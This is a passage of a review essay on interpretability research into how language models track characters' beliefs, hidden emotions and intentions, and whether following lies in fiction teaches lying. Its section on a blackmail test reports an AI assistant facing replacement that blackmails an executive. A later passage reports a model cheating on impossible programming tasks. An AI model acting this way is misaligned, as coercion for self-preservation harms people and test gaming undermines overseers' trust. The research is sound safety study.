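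The text states Anna's belief, but a reader has to infer Tom's from what he saw. Steele and colleagues also tested inferred beliefs, using prompts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. The directions that controlled stated beliefs also controlled these inferred ones, and in base models the effect was 74–97% as strong. So a base model seems to store a belief in the same place whether it reads the belief or infers it.

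Post-training appears to reuse this mechanism, since the value slot in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B closely matched the one in the base model. But post-training can greatly change what a model does with the mechanism. In Prakash and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B scored 87% when the characters couldn't observe each other and 43% when the story specified who could observe whom. The chat version scored 96% and 91%. Some of that difference may come from the long instructions in the CausalToM prompt, which base models aren't trained to follow.

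These prompts are very artificial. They use only a few sentence patterns, colours and names, and they state a character's belief right beside the facts, which ordinary novels seldom do.

### A food truck, a photograph and a list

A router for beliefs could be a piece of machinery for understanding minds, or it could be something more general that also happens to handle minds. Sahin and colleagues tried to find out which by giving Qwen2.5 14B Instruct three kinds of problem with the same structure:

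- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Bob moves it to Juniper Lane, either after she has driven away or while she watches. Where would she go to find it?
- **Photograph:** A photographer takes a picture of the truck either before or after Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Python code:** A program creates a list called b from a list called a, then changes an item in a. If the program used "b = a.copy()", b keeps the old item. If it used "b = a", both names refer to one list, so b changes as well. What is the item in b?

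In each problem, a record of the world either stays accurate or becomes outdated when something changes, but only Alice has a mind. Psychologists have long used the photograph version as a comparison. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence that people have specialized mechanisms for thinking about minds.

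For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, Sahin and colleagues copied the head's output from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer shifted. Some pairs of prompts differed in whether the record was out of date but had the same correct answer. Others had different correct answers, but the record was out of date in both prompts or in neither. In a third set, the prompts differed in both the correct answer and whether the record was out of date.

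The heads that mattered most when the record went out of date were in layers 29–35, and a largely separate group in layers 36–46 mattered most when the answer changed. Across all the heads, the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.21. The researchers conclude that the earlier heads detect a difference between a record and the world, and that the later ones retrieve the answer.

These two effects add up almost exactly. In pairs where both things changed, the sum of a head's two separate effects predicted its combined effect with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for divergence alone and 0.72 for retrieval alone. The result was nearly identical in Gemma 2 27B, a model from another family.

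The main finding is that the same heads detect divergence in all three kinds of problem. Their pattern of effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code. If the model had machinery of this kind only for minds, the pattern for beliefs should match the pattern for photographs at least as closely as the pattern for code, but it matches the pattern for code more closely.

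### Steering a belief with a photograph

The same heads might still carry different signals for different kinds of problem, so Sahin and colleagues tested whether the signals were interchangeable. They chose 22 of the heads that detect divergence in the belief stories. For each kind of problem, they computed the average difference in those heads' outputs between outdated and current records, then used that difference to steer the model on the other kinds.

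They measured the result in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one answer's score by 10 logits relative to another's multiplies the odds in its favour by about 22,000. Relative to random directions of the same size, the direction from belief stories shifted the scores on belief questions towards the wrong answer by 20.9 logits, the direction from photographs by 23.2, and the direction from Python code by 15.6. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the heads, the effect was less than 1 logit.

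The transfer was weaker towards photographs and code, as the table shows. Each figure is the effect of a transferred direction on a problem, as a percentage of the effect of that problem's own direction.

| Source of the direction | Effect on belief questions | Effect on photograph questions | Effect on code questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
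| Python code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal taken from photograph problems steers the model's answers about beliefs as well as one taken from belief problems, which is hard to explain if the signal is specifically about minds. But the low figures for code suggest that the model uses only some of the same mechanisms for all three kinds of problem. The researchers also chose these heads for their effect on belief stories, which may be one reason belief questions were the easiest to steer.

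In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, so the heads might simply be tracking word order. But in the Python programs, copying the outputs of these heads shifted the model's preference nearly as much when the correct answer was at the same position in both programs as when the positions differed.

The Python tests also hint at what the signal means. If a program copies a list and then changes one item of the original, the copy is out of date only for that item. The heads' outputs differed between the copy and the original even for unchanged items, so the signal may mean that a record is separate from the world, rather than wrong on the point in question. For Tom, this would be like marking his whole picture of the morning as unreliable. The evidence is tentative because the outputs matched an item's position in the program even more closely.

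The divergence signal seems to affect the answer by changing where later heads attend. Adding it to stories in which the character had watched the move made those heads attend more to the old location. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, although a control direction computed from shuffled labels also reduced it, to 78%. Subtracting the signal when the character had missed the move also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. So the signal contributes to the answer but doesn't determine it. Sahin and colleagues suggest that it selects the old or the new version, and that a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found then retrieves the word.

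### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

A second group independently found a general mechanism, using different models and methods. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han extended their work on Anna's cup to other contexts that can differ from reality. The cup might be red in reality but blue in a painting, a dream or a film, or it might have been blue yesterday. They tested small models of about 3 billion parameters from three families.

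A few directions trained to control the colour in hypothetical sentences ("If things were different, the cup would be blue") also gave partial control in other contexts, including beliefs. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. Beliefs were no more distinct from hypotheticals than other contexts were. Paintings were a slight exception, because directions trained on them transferred less well.

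In the same study, changing a model's answer about a fact didn't always change its answer about what follows from that fact. The researchers gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen2.5 3B, one set of directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed the recipient it named. Another set always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. In Falcon3, the first set also changed the recipient about half the time.

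Most studies of belief test what a model says a character thinks. But a model could answer correctly about Tom's belief and still fail to use it when predicting what Tom does next. The steering results on Mistral 7B fit this, since steering improved answers about belief much more than answers about action.

### Could code have taught this?

If a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts using a general mechanism, it might not need stories about minds to acquire that mechanism. Programs contain copied values that go out of date, and old timetables, meeting minutes, corrected news reports and encyclopedia articles that give a town's former name all contain facts that have since changed. A model could predict any of these better by keeping the old version of a fact apart from the current one. This possibility weakens the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which fiction about deceived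 people creates the representations that a model later uses to deceive.

The use of the same heads for stories and code doesn't show which kind of text they came from. The model may have learned them from stories first and reused them for code later, or every kind of text may have contributed. Sahin and colleagues studied finished chat models, so they don't know whether the heads arose in pretraining or became more specialised in post-training. To find the source, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without particular kinds of text and check whether the heads still appear.

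There is also evidence that a general mechanism for keeping contexts apart isn't enough to track a character's beliefs. Pythia 2.8B had the highest transfer score in the study of paintings and dreams, so it can keep different labelled contexts apart in much the same way. Yet Pythia models of every size stayed around chance on the test about Ed and his keys. On the prompts in which Carol sees only one of the painters, Pythia 2.8B tended to name the last colour mentioned. It seems able to store a different version of the facts but unable to work out which version a character believes.

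Stories could contribute most by teaching a model when a character's belief should change. Later events can make a photograph out of date but can't change what it shows, whereas a person's belief can change when they see something, hear a rumour, notice a coat worn indoors or think again about an odd remark. Python code offers little practice in tracking such changes. It is plausible, though these experiments didn't test it, that models learn a general way to keep different versions of the facts apart from all sorts of text, and learn from stories when a character's version should change.

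Sahin and colleagues allow for this possibility. They note that not finding heads that respond only to beliefs doesn't prove a model has none, and that their results don't establish whether models reason about minds in any fuller sense. Their stories also follow three fixed templates, and a model might solve them with a very abstract template of its own.

### Nobody here wants anyone to be wrong

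To follow a lie, a model has to handle nested beliefs. Steele and colleagues tested this with prompts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B usually gave the real colour and was right only 9% of the time, while the chat version was right 94% of the time. But the base model scored almost 100% when the prompt told it to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it. It had apparently learned to do both steps in pretraining but needed a cue to combine them.

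To follow a lie, a model must also separate what a character says from what the character believes. Steele and colleagues included reported speech among their contexts, and it fell in the same group as belief. Probes trained on one context were 89–92% accurate on other contexts in its group and 53–76% accurate on contexts in different groups. This similarity between speech and belief is harmless in honest text, because people mostly say what they think. But Mara says something she doesn't believe, and these experiments never included a speaker who did that.

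None of the experiments tests whether a model represents that one character wants another to believe something false. Noor's coworker swaps the milk by mistake, Bob and Carla have no reason to mislead each other, and the owner of the food truck isn't hiding it from Alice. Steele and colleagues call one of their prompts a deception stimulus, but they used it only to see which of three colours the model would name.

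One of Sahin and colleagues' stories comes close. Alice dyes her hair violet, it goes badly, and she avoids telling her friend Jennifer. The model has to say what colour Jennifer would think Alice's hair is. It can answer "brunette" just from the fact that nobody has told Jennifer about the dye, and the answer would be the same if Alice had forgotten to mention it.

In the letter story, a signal for divergence should likewise be the same whether Mara pocketed the letter or never saw it, and it should disappear if Tom watched her take it.

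## Do models represent what a character feels or intends but does not say?

In the experiments on belief, nobody had anything to hide. The closest evidence on concealment comes from research on emotion, since people often hide what they feel, and a researcher can specify exactly what a fictional character is hiding. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including emotions that a character keeps private. They work for Anthropic, which develops Claude, so they could read and change activations that outsiders can't.

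### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers used 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who felt that emotion, and was instructed not to use the word or a direct synonym. In a story about desperation, for example, a man whose rent check has bounced keeps refreshing his bank balance.

They then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is a difference between two averages:

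v(desperate) = mean activations on stories about desperation − mean activations across all the emotions

Some of the vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions in which the activations varied most across a set of emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those directions from the vectors.

Shared vocabulary could still explain part of the result. Barenholtz showed that averaged word vectors can often identify an unnamed emotion in stories of this kind. A better test keeps the wording nearly constant, and Sofroniew and colleagues ran several such tests. In one, a user tells the model how many milligrams of Tylenol they have taken for back pain, and only the number changes. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model replied.

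The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, and the same two differences stand out when psychologists ask people to rate emotions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar arrangement in two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, using Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. So the arrangement isn't unique to Claude or to stories that Claude wrote. But their result tells us little about hidden emotions, because the commenters were mostly not hiding how they felt.

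### Emotions at the moment they matter

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the current phrase and the words about to come, rather than staying active for as long as a character has the feeling. They call the vectors "locally scoped".

In one test, two prompts described an anniversary party in identical words, but the user had first said their marriage was going really well in one and really badly in the other. On the sentence about the party, activations hardly differed between the prompts in early layers but still differed in later ones. The later-layer difference was pronounced just before the model replied, when it was about to either congratulate the user or respond cautiously. Across eight other prompts, activations during the reply correlated at 0.87 with activations just before it, but at only 0.59 with activations at the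 end of the user's message.

The researchers also wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions. When the text referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when the text returns to that person.

In the letter story, we would therefore expect the "afraid" vector to be active when Mara pockets the letter, inactive while she fills the kettle, and perhaps active again when Tom mentions his brother. The vector probably wouldn't stay active all day, even though her fear that he will leave lasts that long. The same applies to the assistant persona. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a short summary of the study, the vectors track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story and may return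 to representing Claude's when the story ends.

### Searching for a feeling that lasts

Because these vectors don't persistently represent a character's feelings, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for others that might by training a single probe to detect a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker showed it. They generated five kinds of text, each preceded by a short scenario that described how one character felt. They trained the probe to distinguish 15 emotions using the activations on that character's lines, and tested it on the 10% of the data they had held out. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

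| What the character does | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion openly | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The figure for hidden emotions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenarios stated the hidden emotion outright. The model didn't have to infer that a calm man was desperate when the text had stated it a few lines earlier. The dialogue may also have contained clues. A language model wrote the scenario and the dialogue together, and a character hiding desperation may talk about different things from one hiding anger, even if neither expresses the emotion. The probe also did slightly worse when the character expressed the emotion openly, which is odd because that should have been the easiest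 case if the probe were detecting emotion in any ordinary sense.

The conversations on neutral topics are the cleanest test, because the speaker's words couldn't reveal the emotion. The researchers took ordinary dialogues and generated only the scenario that precedes each one. Accuracy was much lower on these conversations but still almost six times chance. Some information about the scenario evidently reaches later tokens, although it could be about the subject (an eviction, say) rather than the feeling.

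The probe then failed on a large collection of natural documents. Its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data. Its 76% accuracy on other dialogues of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that the model stores a hidden feeling. But the failure doesn't rule this out. The model could keep a lasting state in a form that a simple probe can't detect, or it could leave the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed.

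### "I am not angry"

A narrower experiment on hidden emotions gave a clearer result. The researchers used the same 15 emotions and paired each emotion a character felt with each of the 14 others the character could show instead, making 210 pairs. They generated 100 dialogues for each pair, or 21,000 in all, with instructions that the character's words should contain no hint of the real feeling.

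In one dialogue, Cameron has been passed over for promotion for the third time in two years. In the scenario, Cameron is desperate, with medical bills mounting, but wants to look professional. When a coworker, Bob, brings up the news, Cameron calmly praises the man who got the job.

For each felt emotion, the researchers averaged the activations on the speaker's lines, whatever emotion the speaker was showing, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vectors had very little similarity in direction to the ordinary emotion vectors. A vector that represented Cameron's private desperation should point in much the same direction as the ordinary "desperate" vector.

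The new vectors respond when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, so Sofroniew and colleagues call them emotion deflection vectors. In natural documents, the one for anger was active when people said "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well have been angry. The one for desperation was active when a character brushed off a worried question by saying it was just family stuff.

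A deflection vector represents more than the speaker's outward calm. It does capture some of that calm, since the one for anger partly resembled the ordinary vectors for "docile" and "hurt". But when the researchers removed almost everything that the deflection vectors shared with the ordinary ones, about 80% of their length remained, and the remainder still responded to unexpressed emotions. For negative emotions, the vectors also made the model more likely to produce words for the unexpressed feeling, so they contain information about what the speaker is leaving out. The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people less often have a reason to hide happiness.

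In one steering experiment, the prompt describes David, who is afraid because a man has threatened to kill him over a $30,000 debt. His friend Alice asks whether she can help. Without steering, David tells her about the threat. When the researchers added the fear deflection vector, he answered, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." When they instead subtracted the ordinary fear vector, he told her about the threat but sounded much less worried. So subtracting fear seems to remove the emotion from the scene, while adding deflection seems to make the character deny it.

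The result for anger was less clear. Under steering, David, whose wife has been unfaithful, didn't deny being angry but said that he was hurt, which could be an evasion or another true feeling. The researchers illustrate the effect with one example for each of four emotions, so it is hard to say how reliable it is. Even so, these vectors meet the relevant standards of evidence better than the earlier probe does. They respond to recognisable cases in text unlike the dialogues that produced them, and adding them changes what a character says in roughly the expected way.

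The name "deflection" doesn't seem to quite fit all the other results. When users insulted the model and it replied politely, the anger deflection vector was active and the ordinary anger vector wasn't, as the researchers would predict. But the deflection vectors also responded to some warm compliments, which the researchers can't explain. The desperation deflection vector was active while the model worked on programming and word puzzles, including a search for a word whose letters added up to a certain number. This vector may represent something broader, such as measured language in a frustrating situation. Most of the dialogues about desperate people would fit that description, but it isn't quite the same as concealment.

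### Whose feeling is it?

To follow Mara's lie, a model also has to keep her feelings separate from Tom's. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with dialogues between a person and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. For each speaker's emotion, they computed one set of vectors from that speaker's own turns and another from the other speaker's turns.

The vectors fell into two groups, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other party's. The direction for the human's emotion while the human spoke was very similar to the direction for the assistant's emotion while the assistant spoke, and the directions for the other party's emotion also resembled one another. The two groups were nearly orthogonal to each other, so a model can represent both people's emotions at once without confusing them. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced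 the human and the assistant with two generic characters, so the model apparently has no special representation for the assistant's emotions.

The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to include the present speaker's reaction to them. The direction for the other speaker's anger partly resembled the directions for the present speaker being "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". When the researchers added the anger direction while the model answered a simple greeting, the model apologised. Adding the direction for the other speaker's fear made the model offer reassurance.

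While Mara tells Tom that the post hasn't come, a model could use one of these directions for her fear and the other for his calm, then reverse them when he answers. A reader of the scene needs to do something similar. But the instructions for these dialogues required both speakers' emotions to be evident from their words. The experiment therefore shows that the model can separate two expressed feelings, but not that it can represent a feeling a character hides, as Mara hides her fear.

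The ordinary emotion vectors probably come mostly from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues measured them in the base model and the finished assistant just before each replied to the same prompts. The two models' activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. This comparison didn't include the deflection vectors, which could come more from post-training, when developers teach the assistant to stay polite under pressure.

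### A polite blackmail email

The researchers also examined the vectors in a test where the model had something to gain from a secret, playing Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex discovers that another system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In some runs, Alex blackmails him. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmails Kyle.

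The ordinary "desperate" vector became active when Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair private, and again when Alex reasoned about how little time it had left. Steering with this vector changed the rate of blackmail. At a strength equal to 5% of the typical size of the activations, the rates were as follows.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
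| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

As the model drafted the blackmail email in careful, businesslike language, the anger deflection vector was active while the ordinary anger vector stayed low. This is the closest the study comes to concealed intent, because the polite wording disguises a threat. But steering with deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects on the rate of blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues reason that if the vector represented Alex's internal anger, adding enough of it should have made blackmail more common. The vector seems to track how the email is worded rather than why Alex sends it.

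A little ordinary anger made blackmail more common, but with a lot of it, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its only leverage. Blackmail takes more than hostility, because the blackmailer has to keep the secret from everyone else.

A state can also affect what a model does without showing in what it writes. In a separate test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. In one run steered towards desperation, the model cheated with no visible sign of desperation in its reasoning. But the researchers had added the desperation themselves, so this doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

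Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions might teach it to mask them, and that this habit could spread to other kinds of deception. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Stored or looked up?

Together, these results suggest that the model represents the act of not expressing an implied emotion, but not that it stores the emotion as a secret. For example, a deflection vector is active when Cameron talks calmly about the promotion, but this is not evidence that the activations would still represent Cameron's desperation during a later conversation about lunch.

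A transformer may not need to keep a character's unspoken feeling or intention represented at every token. When the model processes Tom's question at noon, it can use attention to retrieve information from the sentence in which Mara pocketed the letter. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a character's emotional state may be available through this kind of retrieval. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs are a detailed example of it.

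If this is right, a probe applied where Mara fills the kettle could fail to detect the secret, even though the model will use it two sentences later. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence about what the model can do. A better test would block attention from Tom's question to the sentence about the letter. The model should still predict that Mara will lie if it had already copied the secret forward, but that prediction should weaken if it looks the secret up when Tom asks.

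Retrieval explains stated secrets more easily than unstated ones. Every scenario in the deflection experiment named the hidden emotion, so the model could have retrieved it from the text through attention. The letter story never mentions Mara's fear of losing Tom, so a model would have to infer it, either while reading or when it needed the answer. The Tylenol test shows that the model can infer an unstated emotion from a situation, and the deflection experiment shows that it registers when a character doesn't express a stated one. Neither result shows whether the model does both at once for the same character. This matters because understanding fiction often requires both.

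### Hidden feelings and hidden plans

Detecting hidden emotion, even perfectly, isn't the same as detecting hidden intent, because a character can hide one without the other. Suppose the post really has slipped behind the doormat and Mara hasn't seen it, but she still dreads Tom leaving for Lisbon. She smiles and tells him that nothing has come. She is hiding a feeling, but she isn't trying to deceive him about the post. A practised con artist, by contrast, may be hiding a plan without feeling any strong emotion.

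Sparse autoencoders may provide evidence on intent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers who used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, found features for lying, deception and treacherous turns, in which someone who has seemed cooperative betrays others when an opportunity arises. They cautioned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features, since a model can know about lies without telling them.

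A feature for secrecy could also respond only to the topic. The variants of the letter story would help rule this out. A feature for Mara's intent should be active whenever she means to fool Tom, even if he saw her take the letter, and inactive when the letter slips behind the doormat.

A character's plans affect later events, so if a model represents what Mara is planning, its activations should help predict events well beyond the next sentence. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ahead activations help predict events, though not for secrets in particular. Four open models wrote 500 stories each. Another model divided each story into about 12 main events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. A probe then tried to predict the labels of later events from the activations at the end of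 each event.

The probes beat a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each label for at least the next four events. But a model's activations partly summarize the text so far, and the text alone might be just as informative. To test this, Jung and colleagues trained predictors on a separate model's representations of the text. The probes reliably beat these predictors only for the very next event.

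This gives little support to the idea that models represent a detailed plan for each character, but the labels are too coarse to refute it. Whether Mara burned the letter or relented and left it on Tom's desk, the event would count as a change in the outside world, although the two acts would reveal opposite intentions.

Jung and colleagues also tried steering OLMo 3.1 32B by adding the probe's direction for events that change relationships throughout the story. At one strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. The same method failed in Gemma 4 31B, even though its probe had predicted these events about as well as OLMo's.

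### Naming the murderer early

Mysteries test more directly whether models represent hidden intent, because a murderer's secret shapes the plot from the start. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) treats the culprit as a hidden variable and a reader as anything that assigns each suspect a probability after each paragraph. It distinguishes a brilliant reader, who uses the clues as well as possible, from a gullible one, who takes the story at face value.

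Their main theorem explains how a mystery can be both solvable and surprising. With K suspects, all readers start with an uncertainty of log₂ K bits. Suppose the clues reduce the brilliant reader's uncertainty by C bits on average, and another reader gains G bits less from them. The other reader's prediction loss is then:

loss = log₂ K − C + G

The gullible reader has been misled if their loss is higher than it was at the start. If it is higher by S bits, and the clues lower the brilliant reader's loss by C bits, then the gap G between the two readers must be at least S + C. With eight suspects, for example, everyone starts at 3 bits. If the clues lower the brilliant reader's loss by 2 bits, and the author wants to leave the gullible reader 1 bit worse off than at the start, the gap must be at least 3 bits. No single reader can use the clues well and be badly misled at once, but people can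 have both experiences because they go back over the clues after the reveal, knowing the answer.

One such clue in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is Dr Sheppard's assurance that he has left nothing out. Wagner and colleagues' gullible reader believes it, while their brilliant reader notices that it isn't a denial of guilt.

Wagner and colleagues used language models to simulate readers, including a gullible one. The gullible reader named the right culprit at 36% of the points tested in ten of Christie's Poirot stories and at 66% in nine Sherlock Holmes stories, counting the pages after the reveal, when the answer is obvious. Human readers scored 66% and 75%, respectively, on smaller sets of the same stories. The low score on Christie suggests that she misleads superficial readers but still gives careful ones a fair chance. It isn't evidence of a limit on the model, since the researchers designed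 this reader to fall for misdirection.

A correct guess can also come from familiarity with how mysteries work. Wagner and colleagues had language models write detective stories and tested a simulated reader with experience of the same author's earlier work. Much of this reader's advantage appeared before it had seen any earlier stories, which suggests it relied on familiarity with how models write. Experience can also mislead. In the Holmes story "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the gullible reader did better than people, possibly because the people expected a twist.

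Other tests use better-known stories, which may have been in the model's training data. *WHODUNIT* (2025) is a collection of published mysteries, labelled with the culprit and the point at which the author reveals the answer. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of them and did only 1–3% worse when the researchers changed the characters' names. That small drop rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, but a model could still recognise a famous plot with new names. If the models read the full texts, as *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) reports, the test measures whether they noticed the detective's explanation. *WORTH Benchmark* also points out that tests of this kind mostly score the final answer and don't require the model to identify the sentences that support it.

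Frermann, Cohen and Lapata (2017), in *Whodunnit?*, trained a network on 39 episodes of the television series *CSI* to mark, line by line, whether the perpetrator was being mentioned. Like a viewer, the network could use only the part of the episode shown so far, but it changed its predictions more often than human viewers did. They trained it on the right answers, so the study can't show whether a model would learn to track a culprit just from predicting text.

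All of these mystery tests score answers, and none measures activations before the reveal. Researchers could do this with an open model and newly written stories. They could write each mystery in two versions that share every line of the murderer's dialogue but differ in an earlier scene, so that a different suspect has the motive in each. They could then stop the story before the reveal and test whether a probe identifies the right suspect, and whether moving the activations towards the other suspect changes what the two characters do next. For Mara, the equivalent would be a direction that makes her burn the letter when researchers add the direction and hand the letter over when they remove it, whatever she is feeling.

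## Does following a lie in a story bring the ability to tell one?

A reader can see exactly how Dr Sheppard misleads people and still be unable to write such an account, or not want to mislead anyone. The same could be true of a model that follows Mara's lie.

Telling a lie does seem to require being able to follow one. As *Understanding Large Language Models* explains, a deceiver has to treat another person's false belief as a step in their own plan. Mara can keep Tom at home only through what he believes about the post. It is less clear that anyone who can follow such a plan can also make one. Psychologists have some evidence on this from children.

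### Three-year-olds and a hidden candy

In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) worked with 3-year-olds who told the truth even when that meant losing a prize. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter had her eyes closed. She then asked where it was and chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by lying. All 42 children had told the truth ten times in a row, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

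Some of the children then had six training sessions on theory of mind. In one exercise, they found out that a pencil box didn't contain pencils and had to say what someone who hadn't looked inside would think was in it. The other children had six sessions on quantities and physical concepts. *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015) reports that when all the children played the game again, those with theory-of-mind training lied in about 6 of 10 rounds on average, and the others in fewer than 2. The difference lasted more than a month.

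This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that learning about false beliefs can cause lying. But the children wanted the candy before the training began, and they were dismayed each time the experimenter took it. The training presumably gave them a way to get it, so the result is mainly about ability.

False-belief understanding may also not be what usually limits children's ability to lie. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. How the children's lying developed was predicted by simpler insights, that people want different things and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it, but not by understanding false beliefs. Inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a first response, also predicted it. In the candy game, a child's first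 response is probably to point to the right cup.

Better theory of mind can go with better behaviour. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes a study in which preschoolers who scored higher on theory-of-mind tasks were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. The paper also reviews studies that link higher scores to more frequent and more convincing lies.

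### Lessons about bluffing

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, came closer to testing whether stories about liars teach lying. They recruited 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had received a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag, and told the giver they didn't like it.

About half of the children then spent four weekly sessions reading and discussing stories about misunderstandings, jokes, persuasion and double bluffs. In one story, Hong wants a turn on a swing, so she tells Ming that Ming's mother needs her at home. The teacher asked what each character believed, and what one character could do or say to change what another thought. The other children discussed stories about physical events.

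Two weeks after the lessons, the children received another bad gift. They scored one point if they told the giver they liked it, and a second if they could back up the lie with a plausible explanation. The children who had discussed bluffs and persuasion averaged 0.81 points, compared with 0.21 for the others. Six months later, the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, so the effect had disappeared.

Besides teaching comprehension, these lessons had the children practise thinking up things to say, which is most of what a liar has to do. For example, a teacher asked them what Hong could say to change Ming's mind. The children also wrote their own stories, which the control group didn't do. Improvement on the story questions explained only about 6% of the variation in lying.

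### Does reading fiction help?

In 2013, the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that just reading a short piece of literary fiction improved people's performance on tests of theory of mind. Several careful attempts to replicate the effect failed. *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?*, one of these attempts, was conducted in Japan and found that 30 minutes of reading fiction did not improve people's scores on a test of judging what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. The test may partly explain this result. When the researchers split its 36 photographs into two sets, people's scores on the two correlated at only 0.30, which is low for two halves of one test.

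Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined 53 results from 14 studies. On average, people who had read fiction scored 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations higher on social tasks than people who had read nonfiction or nothing. This would put the average fiction reader ahead of about 56% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. Chang's (2026) meta-analysis, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, estimates the effect on theory of mind at 0.27, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.44.

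Longer exposure doesn't clearly help. In *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes*, Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned adults to read fiction, read nonfiction or avoid reading for pleasure. Both reading groups were to read for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks, a total of 15 hours. Among the 210 people with complete results, the fiction readers did no better than either other group on theory of mind, empathy or social functioning. But the trial probably had too few people, about 70 per group, to detect an effect as small as the one in the 2018 meta-analysis.

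Shared reading may work better for children. *Reading about minds* describes a study in German after-school centres in which 7- to 9-year-olds got better at understanding visible and concealed feelings after eight 90-minute sessions of reading together. Like Gao and colleagues' lessons, these sessions put the stories in a social setting. Perhaps children learn more about hidden motives when somebody helps them notice what a character is hiding.

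### From children to language models

A language model starts with no knowledge of people and learns nearly everything about them from text, so a child who has read everything is a weak comparison. The adults in the fiction trials had spent decades talking to people, and the trials measured what a few more hours of reading added. Fiction could therefore teach models a great deal even if it did very little for those adults.

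Models also learn from text differently than people do, because a model in pretraining has to predict each word a liar says, while a person can skim a novel and miss the lies in it.

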